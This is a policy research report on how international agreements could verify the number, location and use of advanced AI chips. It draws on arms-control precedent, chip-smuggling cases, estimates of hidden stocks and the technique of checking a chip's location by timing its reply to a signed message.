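# Verifying limits on advanced AI chips: what the technology can show and what great powers would let inspectors see

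## What would have to be verified, and how sure must a state be?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a rule. Arms controllers have done this with missiles for decades, and a smaller group of researchers now studies how it would work for artificial intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rule that states might want to check: powerful AI models go into wide use only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security and found them manageable. Other proposals would cap the computation used for a single model, or the size of a data centre. Most ideas for checking such rules start with the hardware.

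### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through an algorithm to produce the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both training and inference use advanced AI chips, processors such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 that are built for large-scale AI work. Companies normally install these chips by the thousand in data centres. Training runs are commonly measured by their total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

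*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for controlling AI through its chips. Chips are physical objects, while data, code and weights are files that a person can share and still keep. Thousands of chips fill a large building and draw a great deal of electricity, so outsiders have something to look for. A government can stop a buyer from getting chips, which it can hardly do with a published algorithm. Anyone who knows the model and number of the chips can work out how much computing they can do.

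Advanced AI chips also come from few firms. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on the newest chips. A verifier counting new chips would therefore have few factories to monitor.

Sastry and colleagues point to several weaknesses in this case. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little computing. Controls also give a state a reason to build its own supply chain. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes two worst-case technical assumptions, that algorithms improve fast and that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If both assumptions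 hold, a limit on chips has to cover small sites as well as huge ones, and somebody has to keep revising it. Chips may still be the best thing to limit, because the other ingredients of AI are much harder to control.

### Four claims

A state that accepts limits on AI could have to back up four different claims:

1. how many advanced AI chips it has;
2. where those chips are;
3. what they are computing (their workload);
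4. what the resulting models can do.

Capability is the hardest of these to check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, and that techniques for looking inside a model cannot yet prove much to anyone else. But the board thinks states could verify the amount and location of computing power now or soon. The rest of this report therefore focuses on claims about number, location and workload.

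They depend on each other more than the list suggests. A reliable count puts a ceiling on what a state can train, because each chip performs only so many operations per second. But a count covers only the chips that inspectors know about, and counting chips in declared buildings cannot prove that a state has no others. Location verification, meaning any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, can show that the declared chips have stayed put. It cannot show how they are being used, and the same chips can answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next.

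Wasil and colleagues focus on two violations, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. Detecting unauthorised data centres means establishing how many exist and where they are, which resembles older problems in arms control. An unauthorised training run, however, may take place inside a data centre that the state has declared and inspectors have visited. Harack and colleagues regard this second problem as the central difficulty. They ask how a state can make a credible statement about the rules its computations follow.

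### Checking a customer and checking a rival

People use the word "verification" for two different processes. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) uses it to mean finding out, with high confidence, whether somebody has violated export controls. In this case, a seller and its government check buyers. Harack and colleagues use it to mean a process by which the members of an agreement assess each other. They call the state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that examines the evidence the Verifier. In many agreements, each side must be both at once.

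Suppose that a data centre somewhere outside the United States holds 10,000 H200s.

In the export case, an American company sold those chips under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, wants to know whether the chips are still in the building, whether the buyer is a front for a company on its restricted list, and whether the use matches what the buyer declared. It has most reason to expect cheating by a middleman who resells chips for money. If 200 of the 10,000 go missing, that is a violation the bureau wants to know about. Avellar's remedies suit this opponent: inspections for high-risk sales, cheaper remote checks of location, and searches of corporate filings for hidden owners. Avellar also argues that a method is worth having even if people can evade it, so long as it makes evasion more expensive. That is surely right for smugglers, who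 stop when the trade no longer pays.

The same building could also fall under a treaty in which its host government promises a rival not to train any model above a certain FLOP limit. That government commands the guards and issues the corporate filings. It may also have laboratories that can open and alter chips, and factories making chips that were never exported. The rival may hardly care about 200 missing chips, but it would care very much about an undeclared second hall. Raising the cost of cheating by some millions of dollars would do little to deter a government that could gain a lead in a technology both sides think decisive. Inspection would also be mutual, so Washington would have to grant the same access to one of its own buildings that it demands to this one.

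The value of a piece of evidence depends on this difference. Wasil and colleagues assume that a party is actively hiding something. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that between geopolitical rivals, the hardware would have to detect and respond to tampering, and several countries would have to audit it before anyone could be confident that it held no secret back door. Avellar suggests that export controls offer a chance to test mechanisms that could later serve an international agreement. That seems a sensible way to find faults, since a method that smugglers can beat will not stop a state. But success against smugglers is only weak evidence that a method would work against a well-funded intelligence service.

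### Three families of method

Wasil and colleagues collect ten methods of verification and sort them by whose cooperation they need.

In the Cold War, "national technical means" referred to a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it could use without the other side's help. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. At the hall of 10,000 chips, these could reveal the cooling equipment on the roof, the heat, the power drawn from the grid, and perhaps the purchase and shipment of the hardware. They are best at finding something large that a state has not tried to hide. A determined government can disguise a site, split it up or put it underground. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for checking workloads, because one state has no reliable way of knowing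 in detail what another computes.

Other methods depend on access, and the state under suspicion must consent to it. An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a data centre, a chip factory or an AI developer. In a data centre, they could read the identifiers on the chips, compare them with the declared inventory, and look for signs of interference. This last task relies on tamper evidence, which means that interfering with a device or enclosure leaves a trace inspectors can find. Inspectors could come at intervals or stay permanently. A treaty could also allow challenge inspections, which one side demands at short notice, possibly at a site the other never declared.

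The remaining two methods, chip location tracking and chip-based reporting, need special hardware. Both are hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that report on its use or limit it. Many designs rely on remote attestation, in which a chip sends a remote verifier cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it runs. With these mechanisms, a chip could report a forbidden use without an inspector seeing the owner's data. But a great many advanced chips already in use lack such functions, owners have physical possession of their chips and could try to tamper with them, and chipmakers and their governments would have to agree to the design.

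The families overlap. Wasil and colleagues concede that inspections of data centres would probably catch a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. An inspector can count the servers but cannot see what they are running. So a treaty that limits only the number of chips could perhaps rely on satellites and visits, but one that limits training runs almost certainly needs hardware of the third kind, or monitoring equipment added to existing data centres.

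### How sure is sure enough?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as ways to give one party greater confidence that another follows the rules. A government has to decide how much confidence to require before it signs. Perfect detection is the wrong standard, because no treaty is "100% verifiable", according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for American legislators.

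Most later writers take their standard for verification from the debate over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, defended the treaty that December in a speech preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He said verification is effective if a state can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train troops on them or maintain their bases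 without American intelligence noticing, and that the missiles would not be a usable force without these activities.

The Reagan administration meant "effective" verification to be stricter than the "adequate" verification of the 1970s. It wanted to catch even minor breaches, because a state that cheats openly on small points does political damage. The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards were much the same in practice when officials had a treaty to defend. Nitze's test is more useful for chips because applying it requires considering what a violation would achieve.

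Wasil and colleagues apply a similar standard. They want verification to be very likely to detect a violation, and to do so before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. Whether a warning is early enough depends on breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to gain a significant advantage after it begins to break the rule. If breakout takes four months and inspectors need six to reach a conclusion, their warning will come too late.

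Nitze's reasoning about hidden missiles applies only partly to hidden chips. A missile becomes less dependable every year if its owner dares not fly it, whereas a chip's owner can test it indoors as often as he likes. A successful training run also leaves him with a file that he can carry out of the building. Bulk still makes hiding difficult, because a stock of chips large enough to matter needs power, cooling and people. But if algorithms improve as quickly as Harack and colleagues assume, a hidden stock that was too small to matter when the treaty was signed could become significant without any added chips.

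A verifier can miss a real violation or raise a false alarm about a party that has kept the rule. A more sensitive test usually misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. To take invented numbers, suppose a test catches 95% of cheating data centres and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one of 1,001 data centres is cheating. The test will raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. A government that treats every alarm as proof will wreck the agreement over false alarms, while one that gets used to dismissing alarms may also dismiss the real one.

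Combining verification methods lowers the chance of missing a violation. If each of two independent methods has a 30% chance of missing it, the chance that both miss it is only 9%. Wasil and colleagues rest much of their case on layering methods this way. But the 9% figure holds only if the methods are independent, and a government that hides a data centre from satellites will presumably also conceal the evidence in customs records.

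The INF debate produced a case of this dilemma. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported for the *Washington Times* that Senator Jesse Helms cited classified defence intelligence estimates that the Soviet Union could have up to 300 more missiles than the 650 it had declared. The State Department and the CIA accepted the Soviet figure. Accepting it risked missing a large violation from the treaty's start, while acting on the higher estimate risked rejecting an honest declaration. Nitze told the senators that the estimates varied and that the Soviet data generally fell within their range.

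*Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) notes that monitoring generally refers to gathering information, and verification to politicians' judgment about compliance. That judgment shifts with what they believe about the other side. In 2002 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, saw no need for detailed verification in a new nuclear treaty with Russia, on the grounds that neither country had any interest in evading it. Few people in Washington or Beijing would say that about advanced AI, so their judgment would have to rely far more on evidence.

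## Can the chips be counted, and would a hidden stock be found?

Inspectors can try to count a country's AI chips by tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, or by searching the country for undeclared data centres. Both methods can miss chips. How much that matters depends on how many chips they could miss and how quickly those chips could train a forbidden model.

### From the lithography machine to the server rack

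In production accounting, an inspector records what enters and leaves each stage of manufacture, then asks about any difference. AI chips go through roughly six stages.

1. Lithography machines print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. A register of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines would cover the plants that can make the newest chips.
2. Fabrication plants turn wafers into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Scher and co-author Lisa Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants making cutting-edge AI chips in 2024. The inspector needs the number of wafers and the share of dies that work.
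3. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the die fast enough to keep it busy. Two or three companies dominate this market, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.
4. Packaging plants join die and memory into a finished chip, which then goes for testing. From here on an inspector can follow individual chips.
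5. Server makers mount the chips in servers and sell them to cloud companies, distributors and other buyers.
6. Each owner registers its chips and their location, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them.

The draft treaty would begin with memory, logic dies and every later stage of production, and add key inputs such as EUV machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divides the work among a system for manufacturing equipment and components, a registry of what chipmakers produce and sell, and a chain of custody for finished chips.

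Records from one stage of production can expose a false entry at another. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip needs five stacks of memory and the memory makers have shipped five million stacks. That is enough for at most a million chips. If the packaging plants report 900,000, the inspector has to account for the other 500,000 stacks, which may be in storage, scrapped, or in 100,000 unreported chips. A cheat would need several companies, often in different countries, to falsify their records consistently.

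Counting works well while the chips are passing through a few dozen factories. After packaging, the number of parties handling them grows quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told American senators on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*.

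### Chips outside the count

China increasingly makes its own AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and projected 80,000 in 2027. SMIC prints these chips with older lithography machines, so a register of EUV machines would not cover their production. Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI chips, is also building its own plants. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Huawei has passed Nvidia as China's largest source of AI computing power, measured by rated performance.

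The supply of high-bandwidth memory still limits how many AI chips China can make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. For now, outsiders can estimate China's memory supply and use it to set a rough upper limit on the number of chips China can finish. As Chinese memory plants grow, that estimate will depend increasingly on records inside China, which foreign inspectors could examine only with Beijing's consent.

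There are also the chips that companies sold before any registry existed. Scher and Thiergart noted that millions of AI chips were already in use and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. According to the paper, much of the remaining 4.5 million can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even for the other 19 million, knowing which company bought the chips is not enough to locate them.

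The public totals are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* builds them from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports, and expresses them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. Governments that could demand sales ledgers would surely produce better estimates. They would also have to account for retired chips, which Epoch does not subtract. Without proof of destruction, a chip that its owner has written off as broken could be running somewhere else.

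An inspector who counts only running servers would also miss chips that are in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. It estimates that about 16 million of these were operating, assuming that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. On that assumption, a fifth of the world's AI computing power was not yet in use.

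### Looking for the buildings

Large data centres are easy to spot when nobody hides them. In August 2026 Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia was operating, because the structure was complete and satellite images showed coloured smears over some of the cooling-tower fans, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site at 170 megawatts (MW) and 81,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), based on imagery, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on the chips.

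Ownership is harder to establish from satellite images. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in the region at 123,000 H100e, but says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods. Analysts may also have missed some sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the open data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

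Electricity use and heat are further evidence. Nearly all the power that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, which infrared cameras may pick up. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, though they expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use. At the same rate, 100,000 would need about 120 MW. A stock of Huawei chips would be easier to notice, because Horinger draws nearly twice as much power for each H100e. But chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year, so the same amount of computing keeps getting harder to detect this way.

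Procurement records could reveal a site before it draws any power. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, whose suppliers keep documents. Undeclared chips may also sit inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses unreported chips hidden among the declared servers, kept in rooms that supposedly hold none, or moved during a visit. Satellites would not help find these chips, so inspectors would need building plans and access to the whole site.

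*How to Catch a GPU* says a facility of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal, but does not rule out concealment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) argues that satellites would be much more likely to reveal a seabed site during construction or maintenance than in operation. The same is probably true on land, so someone has to be looking while a site is being built or maintained.

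### Track the chips or search for the sites?

Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should put most of its effort into tracking chips, mainly because developers can increasingly split a training run between distant sites. A state that wanted to use 100,000 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 places. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to cheat would pay. Each 6 MW site would be unremarkable, because about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW.

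Scher and Thiergart also argue that verification should target chips rather than data centres, because chips are what the treaty restricts and they come from a narrow supply chain. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. Opening every medium-sized data centre to inspection would therefore expose classified government networks, and inspectors would mostly find no AI chips. They still want some searching, and think it may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

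Their point about scattered training is hard to answer. The Chinese sites that Epoch has sized from space hold 81,000 and 123,000 H100e, and their operators were not hiding them, so Epoch's results are no reason to expect success against a disguised site a sixteenth the size. However, scattering makes secrecy harder to keep. Twenty sites need twenty crews, and Baker and colleagues think that an extremely decentralised network would involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk. Wasil and colleagues cite the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that follow from their information. They acknowledge that a determined state might stop its employees from reaching a verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

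The supply-chain argument has weakened since 2024 because outsiders cannot audit the growing Chinese part of the chain. Tracking also does not account for chips that disappeared before it began. If a million chips are missing when a treaty takes effect, they will still be missing even if every later chip is tracked perfectly.

Epoch says that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power, so a registry that had run for two years would cover most of the stock. But this holds only while shipments keep growing. If a treaty froze or sharply cut production, old, untracked chips would remain a large share of the total for years, so stricter limits on new chips would require verifiers to search more for old ones.

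### Smuggling as a test of today's accounting

Export controls are the only large test so far of whether anyone can keep track of these chips. Smugglers are easier opponents than a state, so failure in this test is more informative than success would be.

The best-documented cases are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data, it also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the traffic because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

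The Super Micro case is more than a hundred times larger, but its figures are allegations. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a major maker of AI servers, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The indictment does not name the company. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion over 2024 and 2025. Accounts differ on the amount for April and May 2025. FDD says the defendants allegedly shipped servers worth $150 million in those two months, whereas Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) says the indictment explicitly places $510 million worth in China. Epoch also quotes prosecutors as saying that most of the servers the scheme's intermediary ordered went on to China.

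Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the most useful case for an inspector to study. According to press reports cited by Epoch, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or some may have been in boxes or in places Nvidia never visited. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

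Huang told senators that servers often stay boxed for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia had come to think Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Yet in November 2025 Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, and senators questioned him under oath about that statement, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. At the hearing he conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and spoke of "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and its customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed.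 The Justice Department is still investigating, and Congress is considering further controls, including the Chip Security Act.

A seller with every commercial means of pressure failed to complete a count at one customer's sites. A finding of no diversion is weak evidence if the customer partly blocked the count. Any treaty would have to give inspectors the right to open boxes and specify what happens if the host refuses.

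Epoch's list of publicly alleged diversions totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90% of that, and no conviction or admission supports either figure. One of the better-supported entries is 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, probably reached China.

To estimate total smuggling, Epoch also has to guess how much goes undetected. It combines an estimate based on known diversions with one based on the number and size of sellers in China's grey market. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median depends heavily on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of diversions. Epoch's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for that share, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

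Other estimates are of the same order. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's entire supply, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100e (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). An analyst at the same newsletter had separately estimated 452,000 H100e of smuggled chips through 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because that analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its market estimate.

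Customs statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap does not prove smuggling, but it is about the size the reported cases would suggest. The gap was visible only because Chinese customs published the import figures, which a government hiding a stock from a treaty partner would be very unlikely to publish.

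### How much warning would a hidden stock leave?

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the size that Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful models of 2024. Suppose also that the world has 10 million H100-class chips and one state has hidden 1% of them, or 100,000. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Together the hidden chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass the limit in about 145 days.

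The real stock is larger. One percent of Epoch's end-2025 total of 20 million H100e is 200,000, which reduces the time to 72 days. The table applies the same calculation to other quantities.

| Hidden chips (H100e) | What the number corresponds to | Days to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.25% of the end-2025 total | 289 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% of the end-2025 total | 145 |
| 200,000 | 1% of the end-2025 total | 72 |
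| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | chips unaccounted for in *How to Catch a GPU*, if each equals an H100 | 14 |

The bottom two rows are extreme cases because no government could simply switch on all of those chips together. The smuggled chips went to many buyers, and the million unaccounted-for chips are presumably spread around the world.

For 200,000 chips, the 72 days could stretch to about 94 if scattering the chips made the run take 30% longer. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the time, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Better algorithms matter more in the long run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. A year after signature, the same hidden stock might produce an equally capable model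 in 24 days, and the run would stay well under the treaty's FLOP limit.

Inspectors who needed six months to reach a conclusion would therefore finish long after the training run ended. They have a better chance of finding the chips earlier, while the state is still gathering them. A stock of 200,000 H100s needs about 240 MW, so the state would have to equip one very large building or about 40 small ones, which would take a long time. Good production accounting could alert inspectors during those months. If the state set the chips aside before it signed, inspectors would lose that chance and might have only the length of the training run in which to detect them.

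Whether a hidden stock of chips is a significant violation depends on the rule. An extra 1% would hardly matter under a treaty that only kept two large national stocks at parity, but under a ban on large training runs it could let one side build a model that the ban kept others from building.

To ensure that a forbidden run would take at least six months, a verifier would have to keep any hidden stock below about 80,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the end-2025 total. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, so 80,000 chips will be a smaller fraction of the total each year. Better algorithms will also lower the 80,000-chip limit.

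## Can a chip prove where it is?

A register of chips records where each one should be. An inspector can visit the building to see whether a chip is there, or a distant computer can send the chip a message and time the reply. Members of Congress want to make some kind of location check a condition of exporting advanced chips, and Nvidia has started to demand one from some foreign customers.

### Timing the reply

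A "ping" is a short message that one computer sends another to see how quickly it answers. Ping-based location verification adds a digital signature, so the verifier knows which chip replied. It works in four steps.

1. A server at a known place, or "landmark", sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its own hardware and sends the signature back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
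3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and the verifier checks that the signature belongs to the chip in question.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be. Other landmarks repeat the exchange, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

The distance limit holds because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal moves at speed *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

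*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling to the chip and back. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km and the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km.

That is precise enough for some borders. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, an island in southern China, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 10 milliseconds cannot be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, whatever cable the signal used. Ruling out China is much harder from Hanoi, which lies less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need an answer within about one millisecond.

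Real replies are slower than the formula's ideal because the chip needs time to sign, cables take detours, and messages queue at busy equipment. At the speed of light, each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the circle's radius. In an exercise in *AI Compute Governance*, Amazon's servers answered pings from one valley in British Columbia several times faster than Microsoft's did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that timing methods could place a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

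An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so delay never makes a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. It only enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an unusually large area is a reason to investigate. This protection is weaker if the verifier assumes typical internet speeds to get a more precise location. IAPS points out that a private fibre line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so signals arrive sooner than the verifier expects and the chip seems closer than it is. Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light avoids this error but leaves a larger area where the chip might be.

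A GPS receiver can fix its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, but it calculates that position itself, so the verifier has to trust the position it reports. According to IAPS, equipment costing about $200 can feed a receiver false signals. GPS also works poorly in data centres because it needs a clear signal from the sky. Phone masts and wifi networks could locate a chip to within 50 to 500 metres in cities, but IAPS considers them insecure too, and the chips would typically need an antenna.

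An internet address is even weaker evidence of a chip's location. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's recent B300 chips behind addresses that databases place in China. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that this "is not definitive", because an owner can route traffic through China from hardware that is somewhere else. An owner can just as easily route traffic from chips in China through another country.

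The delay in a reply limits how far away the signer can be, but it locates the chip only if no other device holds the chip's signing key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the method could pick out one chip among millions or resist a laboratory trying to imitate a fingerprint.

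### Pings backed by visits

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, evaluates which kind of check American export officials should use. It compares pings, physical inspections, other ways of geolocating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and "mail-in" inspections, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It finds that only pings and physical inspections are feasible, and that pings are more robust than all the other remote methods.

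The other methods do badly for fairly obvious reasons. Inventory software can report every hour, but the regulator has to trust the company that runs it. A video tour may show real servers in the wrong building. Customers can hardly send in chips for examination every month.

CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. Pings are cheaper than visits and scale better to large numbers of chips. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET favors the same combination and expects that a small number of inspections would be enough.

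Pings and inspections also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose 2% of 100,000 exported chips fail to answer in a given month. Of those 2,000 chips, 1,800 are under repair, faulty or disconnected, and smugglers have taken the other 200. The ping data can't show which 200 were smuggled, so inspectors have to visit, starting with the sites where the silence is unusual. But inspectors can be fooled. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with non-functional replica servers while the real chips go elsewhere. A ping would expose the replicas, because they have no valid key and could not answer.

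CSET also wants companies to try out different methods for a period, after which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require the best one or leave the choice open. It says one body should be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales, and a third party certified by BIS should run the servers. This arrangement would avoid the conflict of interest in having a chipmaker report on its own customers. It would also address the chain of "customers' customers" in which Nvidia says it lost track of its chips.

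CSET gives location verification qualified support. It expects the technique to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says that "significant shortcomings" limit both its effectiveness and its net value, and that these have received too little attention. A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so, as Avellar notes, pings reveal little while chips are in transit or storage. They would not have shown how many of Megaspeed's servers were still in boxes. American authorities have used a cruder tool for chips in transit, secretly placing trackers in selected shipments that they were already investigating, according to *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters story reprinted by Harapan Daily.

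Even an accurate location may not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. In many cases, Chinese companies can legally rent chips in other countries, and those chips would pass every location check.

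### What would it cost?

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timing system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET, which was assessing different costs, calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial".

The IAPS figure of a million dollars is for a software-only scheme that would only show that chips are not in a forbidden country. IAPS treats locating any chip anywhere as a separate problem, which it considers unsolved in several respects. A million dollars would cover little of the cost of the permanent system CSET has in mind for enforcing export controls, in which somebody keeps track of each chip's intended location through every sale, runs the servers, and sends inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

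The servers alone may cost more than the early estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only ten servers over four years, which might be enough for a few high-risk countries but surely not for the world.

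These sums are all small compared with the trade they would protect, since the servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme alone were worth $2.5 billion. The main expense is likely to be staff, because a system that produces thousands of leads a year is of little use to a bureau that can investigate only a few dozen.

### Could Nvidia do it all along?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed mandatory location checks in March 2026, calling the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Executives say compulsory tracking would discourage export deals, and other trade groups' main objection is that Chinese competitors would gain the business, according to *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, a *Wall Street Journal* article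 carried by Hindustan Times.

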